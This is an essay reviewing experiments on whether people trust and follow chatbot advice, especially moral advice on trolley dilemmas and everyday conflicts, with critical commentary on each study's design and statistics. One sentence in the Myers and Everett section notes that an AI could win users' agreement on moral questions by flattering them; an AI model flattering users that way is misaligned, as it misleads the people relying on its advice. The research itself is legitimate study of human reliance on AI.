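Competence made people trust the chatbot more but didn't make it seem more human, while shared feeling made it seem more human but didn't increase trust. The population quiz showed a similar pattern, but here the researchers varied these traits themselves. However, a chatbot told to be incompetent gives poor answers, so participants may have been judging its text rather than its mind. They also compared many versions in one sitting, which makes differences easy to notice, and rated their trust without acting on any advice.

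Kadambi and colleagues assigned some participants to talk about relationships or lifestyle and others about biology or history. The topic explained little of the variation in ratings overall, though personal topics strengthened people's sense that their partner was humanlike and close. Each half of the study had only about 14 people per topic, so only a large difference would have shown that affective empathy increases trust on personal questions.

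### Chatbots that give moral advice

Beliefs about an AI's feelings and intentions ought to matter more when its advice is about what is right. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants first talked about stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma, which for some involved a risk of death. The chatbot gave either utilitarian advice, which accepts harm to one person for a better overall outcome, or deontological advice, which follows a rule against causing harm.

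Tone alone had little effect on whether people thought the chatbot could make moral choices or feel moral concern. When the stakes were low, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more caring and trustworthy. When lives were at risk, they thought the formal one had more moral agency and more emotion, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. Overall, they saw slightly more moral emotion in utilitarian advice than in deontological advice. Zhang suggests they took the utilitarian advice as concern for saving lives rather than unfeeling calculation.

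People seem to want more than a calculation from a moral adviser, but they don't necessarily look for it in a friendly tone. This conclusion is tentative. The study combined two tones, two levels of stakes and two kinds of advice, which left eight groups of about 56 people, few for detecting patterns that depend on all three. Participants also rated the chatbot after hearing its view, so those who agreed with the advice may have rated its character more generously.

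In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all aged 18 to 23. Participants imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT about moral dilemmas, such as abortion or a conflict between religious belief and personal choice. They then rated the chatbot's intelligence, likeability, agency (its ability to act on its own intentions) and ability to tell right from wrong.

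With the other ratings held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in the chatbot's perceived agency went with a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in its perceived moral ability, compared with 0.21 for likeability and 0.20 for intelligence. Seeming humanlike or alive was linked to perceived moral ability only through agency. People who found the chatbot more lifelike also thought it acted more independently, and those who thought so credited it with more moral ability.

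This modestly supports the view that people treat AI as an agent on moral questions, because people don't think a tool such as a thermometer needs intentions to work well. But all the ratings came from one questionnaire about an imagined conversation, so someone with a high opinion of chatbots could have rated the chatbot highly on every item. Liew and colleagues did not measure whether people thought the chatbot had feelings or whether they would follow its advice. A person may consider an adviser morally capable and still disagree with it.

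### A competent adviser without feelings

On factual questions, people seem to rely on an AI as they might rely on a good accountant, for its knowledge rather than its feelings. This counts against the version of the agent reading in which people follow an AI because they see it as a friend. It is weaker evidence about whether they see it as an expert or an instrument. The intelligence that predicted advice-taking in the population quiz included considering, deciding and planning, which few people would attribute to a calculator, but also memory, which many would attribute to any computer. The ratings can't show which of these qualities people had in mind when they switched answers. Colombatto and colleagues also had no human adviser for comparison, and participants might have been just as wary of a person who seemed very emotional.

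Some people may take an AI's advice because it is not a social partner. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, studied attachment anxiety, a lasting tendency to worry about rejection. In their first experiment, 196 people did a judge-adviser task in which they estimated a person's body weight from a photograph and received advice from an AI or a human. The more anxious participants were about attachment, the more weight they gave to the AI's advice, while their use of human advice hardly varied with anxiety. Attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep others at a distance, had no clear relationship with which source people preferred.

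The second experiment, with 248 people, tried to induce a secure, anxious or avoidant state of mind before the same task and found the same pattern. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation, but many experiments that briefly induce a state of mind have failed to replicate.

Shu and colleagues suggest that anxious people find AI advice attractive because it seems objective and carries no threat of rejection. Their task is a weak test of that idea because there is little risk of rejection in getting a stranger's guess about a photograph. If the idea is right, the effect should be larger for advice about embarrassing or intimate matters, where admitting the problem to another person is itself uncomfortable.

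## Moral advice from AI compared with moral advice from people

Someone who asks an AI which of two countries has more people can look up the answer and adjust her trust in the AI. She can't check advice about whether to move her father into a care home in the same way, because her friends, and even professional ethicists, may disagree about what she ought to do. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early artificial moral adviser (an AI system that gives people advice on what is right). A medical ethicist trained it by rating possible responses to cases, such as a patient refusing treatment, against four moral duties. The program needed one right answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at best predict what its own trainer would advise.

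When a moral question has no agreed answer, researchers can't give an adviser a good or bad track record or identify over-reliance. But they can give two groups opposite advice. If both groups follow their advice, people are not simply recognising good advice, because the two pieces of advice can't both be right.

Whether people see AI as an agent or as a tool, the prediction is that it will influence them less than a person would on moral questions. People would hesitate to take moral advice from an agent whose values they doubt, or from a tool that has nothing to measure.

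### The trolley problem

Many of these experiments use a version of the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die.

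Utilitarian advice recommends the sacrifice in both versions, because one death is a better outcome than five. Deontological advice can appeal to Immanuel Kant's rule against using a person merely as a means, since pushing the stranger uses his body to stop the trolley. It is less clear whether the rule forbids hitting the switch, because that plan would work just as well if no one were on the other track. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

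### Opposite advice from ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times in slightly different words, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a "moral advisor".

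In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge version with new participants. The table shows the percentage who thought it right to push the stranger when the advice came with reasons.

| Experiment | Named source | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Moral adviser | 72 | 17 | 55 |
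| 2023 | ChatGPT | 63 | 25 | 38 |
| 2025 | Moral adviser | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | 70 | 27 | 43 |

The advice reversed the majority's judgment regardless of which source the researchers named. In the switch version, its effect was smaller but still clear, and again did not reliably depend on the source.

Krügel and colleagues slightly overstate ChatGPT's influence when they conclude that it was almost the same as the moral adviser's. In the bridge dilemma, advice credited to ChatGPT made 17 points less difference in 2023, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance, and 14 points less in 2025. The gap was only 5 points when the researchers removed the reasons from the advice. These results suggest that people discount ChatGPT's moral advice somewhat, but much less than one would expect if they thought a chatbot should not be giving it. The comparison was also a hard one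 for ChatGPT, because "moral advisor" sounds like an expert, and a friend or a stranger might have had less influence.

Neither experiment included a group without advice. But since most people normally disapprove of pushing the stranger, the advice to push him probably accounted for most of the effect.

The figures may overstate how much such advice affects a typical reader. In 2023, the researchers counted only participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. That left 767 of 1,851 people, or 41 percent. The excluded participants who had skimmed the advice were probably less affected by it. Participants also hadn't committed to a view before reading the advice.

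When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80 percent said yes. Most of them could have been right, because a difference of 38 points between two groups could arise if the advice had changed the minds of only 19 percent of the people in each.

Better evidence comes from how participants thought they would have judged without advice. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so these hypothetical judgments should have been about the same in both groups, but they differed according to the advice. When the advice was credited to ChatGPT, the hypothetical judgments differed at least as much as the actual ones, so many participants must have mistaken a view they had just read for one they already held. Fewer believed that others would have judged the same way without advice (67 percent).

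### Other dilemmas and everyday conflicts

A result from a single dilemma about a stranger on a bridge may not hold for moral questions in general. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, ran four studies with a wider range of dilemmas and found no meaningful difference in any of them between how persuasive AI and human advisers were.

In the first study, 1,168 people, mostly students at a German university, judged nine scenarios. One group received no advice. The others received utilitarian or deontological advice, chosen at random for each scenario, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. ChatGPT had written all of it. Deontological advice multiplied the odds of a deontological choice by 1.75 when attributed to the AI and by 1.78 when attributed to the human. For a typical participant and scenario, the probability of that choice rose from about 42 percent to 56 or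 57 percent. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect from either supposed source.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the bridge experiments, where advice to push the stranger seems to have been very effective. The choice of scenarios may explain part of the disagreement. Wolff's analysis pooled life-and-death conflicts with choices such as whether to take a train or a bus, where it is unclear what would make one option utilitarian and the other deontological.

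Wolff's participants chose what the AI recommended 55 percent of the time and what the human recommended 54 percent of the time. Because the advice was random, someone who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time. The advice therefore had little influence overall, so any difference between the two sources was likely to be small. The similar odds for deontological advice are better evidence that the two had equal influence, but each estimate is uncertain. The true figure for the AI could plausibly be between 1.4 and 2.2.

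The later studies tested more demanding situations. In the second study, participants faced 20 everyday conflicts between their own interests and someone else's. Both altruistic and selfish advice changed their decisions, and the AI was again as persuasive as the human. How close participants were to the other person affected how much the advice influenced them overall, but did not make either adviser more persuasive than the other.

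In the fourth study, participants decided first and then received advice, as in a judge-adviser task. They often changed their decisions when the advice disagreed with them, especially in everyday conflicts and when they had first made a utilitarian choice in a life-and-death dilemma. Advice from AI and from people again had comparable effects. Moral advice can therefore change decisions people have already made, which the bridge experiments could not show.

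In the third study, participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. This tests distrust well, because participants who doubt the AI can side with the human. When the two disagreed, participants chose according to what the advice recommended and how helpful they found it, with no general preference for the human. Those who felt similar to the human adviser were more likely to follow the human, and those with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to follow the AI. As with the investors in Musso and Kappes's experiments, some people can care about the source even when the averages are equal.

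Researchers have found similar results outside Europe and the US. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) reports that ChatGPT's advice affected Japanese participants much as expert advice did.

### Lower trust in artificial moral advisers

People nevertheless say that they trust an AI less on moral questions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first two, participants read a dilemma, gave their own judgment and then saw advice from either an AI or a human expert. Both advisors gave the same recommendation and one-sentence justification. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. Another was whether to redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with several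 patients to a room with one.

In both studies, participants trusted the AI less than the human and were less willing to trust it on other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. Still, they tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

The advice itself also affected trust. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers, both human and AI, less when they advised harming someone as a means of saving others, as in the baby dilemma. When the death was a side effect, as in the gas dilemma, participants tended to trust utilitarian advisers more. Most participants agreed with the utilitarian choice in those cases, and people trust advisers who agree with them. After Myers and Everett accounted for each participant's own judgment, they found that utilitarian advisers were trusted less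 in both kinds of dilemma.

The second study added dilemmas that did not involve killing. In one, a father could donate his savings to a charity that prevents malaria abroad or help to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants had less trust in an adviser who recommended the malaria charity, but mainly because they disagreed with the recommendation. In the dilemmas about killing, disagreement did not explain all of the distrust. The remaining distrust was stronger towards human advisers than towards AI, perhaps because people think worse of a person who recommends killing than of a program that does.

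Participants who agreed with an AI about a dilemma still expected to disagree with it on later questions more than they would with a human whose view they shared. They seem to have regarded good advice from an AI as partly luck. An AI can overcome this suspicion on factual questions by being right repeatedly, but on moral questions users can observe only how often it agrees with them, and an AI could agree often by flattering them.

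The last two studies looked at what people expect an AI to recommend. In the larger one, 377 participants read how four unnamed advisers answered three versions of a dilemma about killing one colleague to save the others from a bomb. One adviser always recommended killing, and another never did. A third recommended it only when the number of people to be saved rose from 5 to about 1,000. The fourth changed its answer only when the person making the decision was a woman instead of a man, a morally irrelevant detail. When participants had to choose which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 percent picked the one that always recommended killing, about twice what guessing would produce. Participants most trusted the adviser that never recommended killing, even over the one that took the number of lives into account.

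People therefore seem to expect an AI to calculate, which they don't much like in a moral adviser. The expectation may be partly right, since *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on the switch and bridge dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

Myers and Everett measured trust, and they acknowledge that their studies don't show whether people would act on the advice. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Krügel and colleagues.

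### A newspaper ethics column

Low trust might be justified if AI gave worse moral advice than people do. Researchers have no agreed set of correct answers to check moral advice against, but they can hide its source and ask people how good it seems. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, did this with 299 US adults, who rated moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human writers were undergraduates, so the standard for comparison was fairly low.

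Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

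Such ratings may partly reflect how well the advice was written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that style explains why people rated the AI's moral reasoning more highly. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style to use. They also used 20 dilemmas from the column that were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, so it could not have repeated Appiah's published answers.

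Their pilot study involved members of the public, business students and a panel of 18 experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi. None of them knew who had written the advice. Participants who rated each piece of advice separately found the two sources about equally useful. Others saw both replies and had to pick the more useful one, and 57 percent of the time they picked the AI's. Members of the public chose it in 60 percent of cases, the experts in 56 percent and the business students in 51 percent, but only the public's figure was reliably above one half.

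The main experiment tested how much the source of advice matters when people know it. Each of the 642 participants considered five dilemmas under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | A human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT to advise them | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | The more useful reply | 46.8% |
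| Both replies, without their sources | The more useful reply | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues suggest that people become less averse to an AI's ethical advice once they have seen how good it is. The rise from 27 to 47 percent fits this, but the researchers also changed the question. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second group judged two finished texts. Someone might prefer to ask a human and still think the AI wrote the better reply. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to show people the replies and then ask whom they would consult next time.

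The second and third groups answered the same question about the same replies, so the difference of about 7 percentage points between them is the effect of naming the sources, which put the AI at a small but real disadvantage. Participants who knew the sources rated Appiah's advice about 0.3 points higher than the AI's on a seven-point scale. There was no reliable difference in ratings among participants who didn't know the sources.

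In four of the 20 dilemmas, however, people chose the AI less often after reading the replies. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others (one concerned moving unattended beach gear), and Appiah had said clearly what to do, while the AI's advice was more abstract. People may mostly want an answer when they ask for advice on a small problem.

Neither Meincke and colleagues nor Dillion and colleagues tested whether anyone followed the advice. High ratings also don't prove that the advice was morally right, since the raters could judge it only by their own moral views. But the ratings do make it harder to attribute distrust of AI moral advisers to the quality of what they write, particularly as both models are now old.

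### A robot adviser for military cadets

Most of these participants had only just met their adviser. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with theirs for three months. As part of a course, the cadets did command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and analysed threats. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

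The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Their five options ranged from saving all the civilians but losing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers but losing all the civilians, with about 4 million deaths. After each cadet chose an option, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and the cadet chose again. The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet chose a third time.

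After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice (49 percent), as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 percent). After the second, 28 of these 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice. Across all 62, about a third finished with an option that protected civilians more than their first choice had, and only one with an option that protected them less. The advice to protect civilians had the more lasting effect, but it was also the second of the two recommendations.

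The cadets' written explanations were much less favourable to the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another said the robot was a program that saw only the end goal. A third called it "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". Some cadets also criticised the human assistant, and one called him an idiot, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

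With so few cadets, the equal percentages are weak evidence of equal influence. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 26 percentage points. The study also had no group that chose again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers kept asking.

The explanations and the percentages may not describe the same cadets, either. About half of the cadets with a robot kept their original choice after its first recommendation, and at least one of them said this was because they distrusted its morals.

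### Distrust without resistance

The 2025 bridge experiment gives better evidence that people can follow advice from an adviser they distrust. After making their judgment, participants rated their adviser's moral authority from 0 to 6, giving ChatGPT 2.28 on average and the moral adviser 2.91. ChatGPT also scored lower among participants who had followed advice that came with reasons, at 2.79 against 3.19, so the low ratings did not come only from people who had rejected its advice.

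This pattern fits neither reading well. If people treat ChatGPT as an agent with less moral authority, they should follow it less, but the differences in the bridge experiments were small. If they treat it as an instrument, it is odd that they follow it at all on a question where an instrument has nothing to measure. Yet the way people talk about AI advisers partly fits both readings. They distrust an AI that recommends killing someone, much as they distrust a person who does, which suggests that they see the recommendation as a sign of character. They also expect an AI to calculate, and they blame people more for listening to it, as if its advice were a poor excuse.

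One explanation is that the source hardly matters because people want to escape the dilemma. Krügel and colleagues argue that choosing between two terrible options is a burden, and that any advice offers an easy way out. Wolff similarly describes moral advice as a mental shortcut that saves effort. People may use a chatbot as they would a coin toss, to settle a hard choice without crediting it with moral insight.

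This can't be the full explanation. Participants in Wolff's fourth study had already made their decisions, so they no longer needed a way out, but opposing advice still changed many of their minds. When two advisers disagreed in the third study, participants chose between them according to what each recommended and how helpful it seemed, so they were apparently paying some attention to the advice itself. Some participants may have taken the advice as a consideration they had overlooked, which they could do without trusting the adviser.

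Researchers could test the coin-toss explanation by telling a third group that ChatGPT had argued both ways in the bridge experiment and that chance had decided which answer they would see. If these participants followed the advice as much as the others did, their judgments would not depend on any belief about the adviser, and neither reading would explain them. If they followed it much less, people must normally assume that some judgment lies behind the advice, even when they say they don't trust it.

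Distrust may also matter more outside these experiments. Participants risk nothing by approving of pushing an imaginary stranger, but a person deciding about her own father has more reason to consider whose advice she is taking. She may also never ask an AI, since people in the newspaper experiment chose an AI for only 27 percent of the dilemmas before seeing any advice.

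## Whether people follow the reasons or the adviser

A chatbot could persuade a woman in two ways that her father should move into a care home. It might point out that he has fallen twice this year while home alone, and she might see for herself why that matters. Or it might simply recommend the home, and she might defer to it, believing the move is right because the chatbot recommended it and not because she has judged the reasons.

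People can follow the reasons and the adviser at once. She might find the point about the falls fairly convincing and also assume that the chatbot is usually right about such things. The experiments on moral advice described so far mostly count any change of answer as influence, whether it came from the reasons or from trust in the adviser. The difference matters for the tool and agent readings, because a tool such as a thermometer gives no reasons. People who treat AI as a tool of this kind can only defer to it, and should do so only as far as it has proved accurate.

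### The case against moral deference

Deference is normal on factual questions. Most people who believe that there are more than four phases of matter learned it from a physicist or a textbook and haven't verified it themselves. Many philosophers think something is wrong with forming beliefs about right and wrong in the same way. *A plea for moral deference* lists some of their descriptions of it, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

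Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, made an influential case against deferring to others on moral questions in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She thinks people should aim for moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs. On her account, which *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises and disputes, someone who understands a moral matter can explain why an action is right or wrong, follow other people's explanations and reach her own conclusions. A woman who takes the chatbot's word about the care home may be right, but she couldn't explain the decision to her brother, or work out whether it would still be right if a neighbour offered to visit every day. Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) also discusses the worry that relying on other people's moral views damages one's character. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* links the objection to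 Kant, for whom a person must act because something is her duty, not merely because someone told her to.

The usual reply is that relying on someone else's word can be second best without being bad. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post answering Hills, grants that another person's word gives us at most knowledge, not understanding, but argues that ignoring reliable advice would not help us understand more. The father is better off if the decision is right, whoever worked it out, and his daughter can still ask why it was right.

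This defence works only if the adviser is reliable. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, argue that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because it produces text from statistical patterns and has no commitment to truth. That reason seems insufficient, since a thermometer has no commitment to truth either, and it is sensible to believe an accurate one. The harder problem is checking whether a moral adviser is reliable, because there is no agreed set of answers to compare its advice with.

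### How an experiment can separate the two

If people defer to advisers they think well of, the same text should influence them more when it comes from a better adviser. If they judge the reasons, the adviser shouldn't matter much, but removing the arguments or making them worse should make the advice less persuasive. Researchers can therefore test which is happening by varying the adviser's quality, the arguments, or both.

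The second test has a weakness, because arguments may make advice more influential even if people take them as a sign of competence and don't weigh them. Something like this seems to happen on factual questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an explanation with a model's answer gave the correct answer 78 percent of the time when the model was right and 17 percent when it was wrong. Without an explanation, they did worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent but did not help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

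The opposite result is also ambiguous. If arguments add nothing, people may be deferring, or they may already have thought of the arguments themselves.

### Advice with the arguments removed

In a 2025 experiment on the bridge version of the trolley problem, Krügel and colleagues randomly assigned 1,269 people to eight groups. Each group received advice either to push the stranger or not to push him, with or without an argument, attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push.

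| Named source | Argument given | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78 | 19 | 59 |

The arguments did not make the advice more influential under either label. Averaged over the two labels, the effect of the advice was 6.5 points smaller with an argument than without one. If the eight groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 9 points, so an argument probably added no more than 2 or 3 points to the effect.

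Participants gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral adviser but found its advice more plausible, even though the text was the same. The moral adviser did not have clearly more influence, and removing the arguments from the advice did not matter, so neither authority nor plausible arguments seem to have driven participants' judgments. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people may justify their judgment after the fact, finding advice plausible because they have already followed it.

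The researchers' main explanation is that advice offers an easy way out of the dilemma, though *Justification optional*, the version they published in 2026, says only that it "might". The experiment did not test this directly. They inferred it from the failure of other explanations, but one of those, that participants supplied their own reasons, deserves more credit than they give it. Most people can think of the main arguments about the bridge without help, namely that five lives outweigh one and that nobody may use a person as a means. A bare recommendation to push may have led participants to dwell on the five lives and change their judgment for that reason.

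### An adviser with a bad record

Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others, which people are more likely to bring to a chatbot than trolley problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, marked their opinion on an unnumbered slider that the researchers scored from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

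In the first study, 189 people read advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy". Opinions after selfish advice and after altruistic advice differed by about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but he did not detectably persuade them more. The margin of error on the difference in persuasion is about 11 points, so this study alone is weak evidence of equal influence.

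The second study gives stronger evidence that the adviser's quality matters little. Its 490 participants first gave their opinion on either the laptop or a dilemma about a used car. They then helped test "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give either very useful advice or advice that only looked useful. Each participant typed in two of their own problems and read the replies. When one asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, the bad version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Finally, everyone received sensible advice on the original dilemma, apparently from the same AI, and gave their opinion again.

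Participants had noticed the difference, rating the good version's advice at 38 and the bad version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50 before the final dilemma. But the AI's record had no detectable effect on its influence. Selfish and altruistic advice moved opinions about 24 points apart when it came from the good version and 29 points apart when it came from the bad one. Allowing for chance, a bad record could have reduced the AI's influence by about 5 points at most.

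Jones and colleagues found that people responded to an AI's record on factual questions if they learned the right answers. Here participants could tell without feedback that the bad advice was useless. But it was useless rather than immoral, so they may have learned little from it about the AI's values. The final advice was also much better than the earlier advice, and participants who had used the bad version raised their rating of its quality from −33 to about 1 after reading the final advice. Some may have decided that the AI was erratic and happened to give a good answer this time.

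### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

These two studies make it unlikely that people follow advice in proportion to their opinion of the adviser. Participants could instead have been judging the reasons, which were the same whatever the label or the record. Landes and colleagues tested this in a third study, with 663 people. Everyone used the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. Some participants read the same reasons as before. Others read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, added to keep the length similar. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

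The recommendation without reasons moved opinions about 7 points towards the selfish option. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the version with good reasons, and concluded that people were mostly deferring to the adviser. Their published figures imply that the version with good reasons moved opinions about 10 points. The 3-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 4, so the reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect. The study establishes that a recommendation can change opinions on its own.

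Absurd reasons moved opinions about 7 points the other way, towards altruism. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. Nobody in the study answered twice without receiving advice, so some of the movement could come from being asked again. If people drift 3 points towards altruism on a second answer, the bare recommendation moved them 10 points away from altruism and the absurd reasons moved them only 4 points towards it. With or without such a drift, absurd reasons were clearly less persuasive than no reasons.

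Participants' own accounts did not match their behaviour. Those who had read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but they did not reliably change their answers more. Participants mostly denied that the AI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their minds.

Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues found something similar in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), when they planted errors in an AI's moral reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one scenario with a picture, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning for that verdict.

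| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 16 | 4.21 |
| A step left out | 39 | 4.00 |
| A contradiction | 69 | 3.52 |
| An invented detail | 66 | 3.38 |

Agreement hardly fell when the reasoning left out a step, but it did fall when the reasoning contained a visible fault. Before giving their opinion of the verdict, participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, so they were probably more alert than ordinary users. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

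The "good enough" account doesn't fit either the tool reading or the agent reading well. People check both tools and human advisers for obvious faults. A driver ignores a navigation system that directs her into a river, and a patient ignores a doctor who gives absurd reasons. But people normally remember such faults too. Someone whose thermometer had shown 60 degrees inside a refrigerator would stop believing it, even if its next reading was plausible, and people normally give less weight to a person who has just talked nonsense. Participants showed no sign of carrying their opinion of the source over to its next piece of advice, and seem to have judged each answer almost as if they didn't know who had given it.

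That also weakens the philosophical defence of deference in these cases. Deferring to an adviser is rational because she is reliable, but these participants were moved about as much by an adviser they had good reason to think unreliable.

### An AI that explained itself and one that did not

An experiment in Russia suggests the opposite. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch developed in the 1950s, in which a participant hears other people agree on an answer that seems wrong and then gives her own. The researchers, at the bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, mostly variants of the trolley problem. Participants rated each action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary), first aloud and then on a private form.

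A control group answered the dilemmas without hearing anyone else. A second group was on a video call with six other people, who were secretly working for the researchers and gave identical answers. A third group heard answers from a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI system doing the same task, and a fourth group heard the same voice add a sentence or two of ethical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what most people would say.

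The researchers scored conformity on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 with the human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was large (d = 0.80), while the difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority could be due to chance. But with only about 40 people per group, the majority could still have been more influential than the AI that gave reasons, by as much as that AI was more influential than the one that gave none.

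The human majority also mainly influenced what participants said aloud, not what they wrote privately. In that group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from those on the private form, compared with 2.6 percent for the reasoning AI and 0.8 percent for the bare one. One participant in the bare-AI group explained why disagreeing with it was easy: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." This supports the prediction, based on the tool reading, that disagreeing with an AI has no social consequences.

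The paper by Venerina and colleagues has some serious problems. They describe the index as distance from the control group's answers, but they also say that the AI and the majority opposed those answers, so a low score would mean resistance. They presumably measured distance from the scripted answers instead. If they didn't, the results would have to be read in reverse. They also call the scripted answers deontological, but one justification they quote favours an option because it "preserves more lives", which is a utilitarian reason. Finally, they give no score for the control group, so although the bare AI had less influence than the other two sources, it isn't clear that it had none.

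### Why the results conflict

If the reported pattern is right, reasons made a large difference in Russia and little or none in the other experiments. National differences might explain this, but only if Russians care more about an AI's reasons in particular, since a general liking or distrust of AI would not be enough. No experiment has tested whether they do.

Social pressure explains much of the human majority's influence, but it doesn't explain the AI results well. In both AI groups, participants' private written answers were almost identical to what they had said aloud, so any effect the reasons had on the spoken answers extended to the private ones too.

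The task seems the most likely cause. Krügel and colleagues gave each person one piece of advice, and the AI in the third study by Landes and colleagues had just given several good answers. The Russian participants, however, heard a voice repeatedly contradict ordinary moral opinion. Those who heard no reasons often said in interviews that the system was under-trained, and one called it "simply a soulless machine". Hearing reasons may have kept other participants from seeing the strange answers as malfunctions. If so, the "good enough" account would mean that arguments matter a great deal when advice seems unacceptable but little otherwise.

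This would also be consistent with the second study by Landes and colleagues. In that study, the AI with the bad record kept its influence, but its final advice always came with good reasons. The researchers tested bare recommendations only from an AI with a good record. Nobody has tested a bare recommendation from an AI that has just been talking nonsense, which is roughly what the Russian participants with the bare AI thought they were getting. An experiment could fill this gap by testing AIs with good and bad records, each with and without reasons. If an adviser needs either a decent record or decent reasons to influence people, only the AI with a bad record and no reasons should lack influence.

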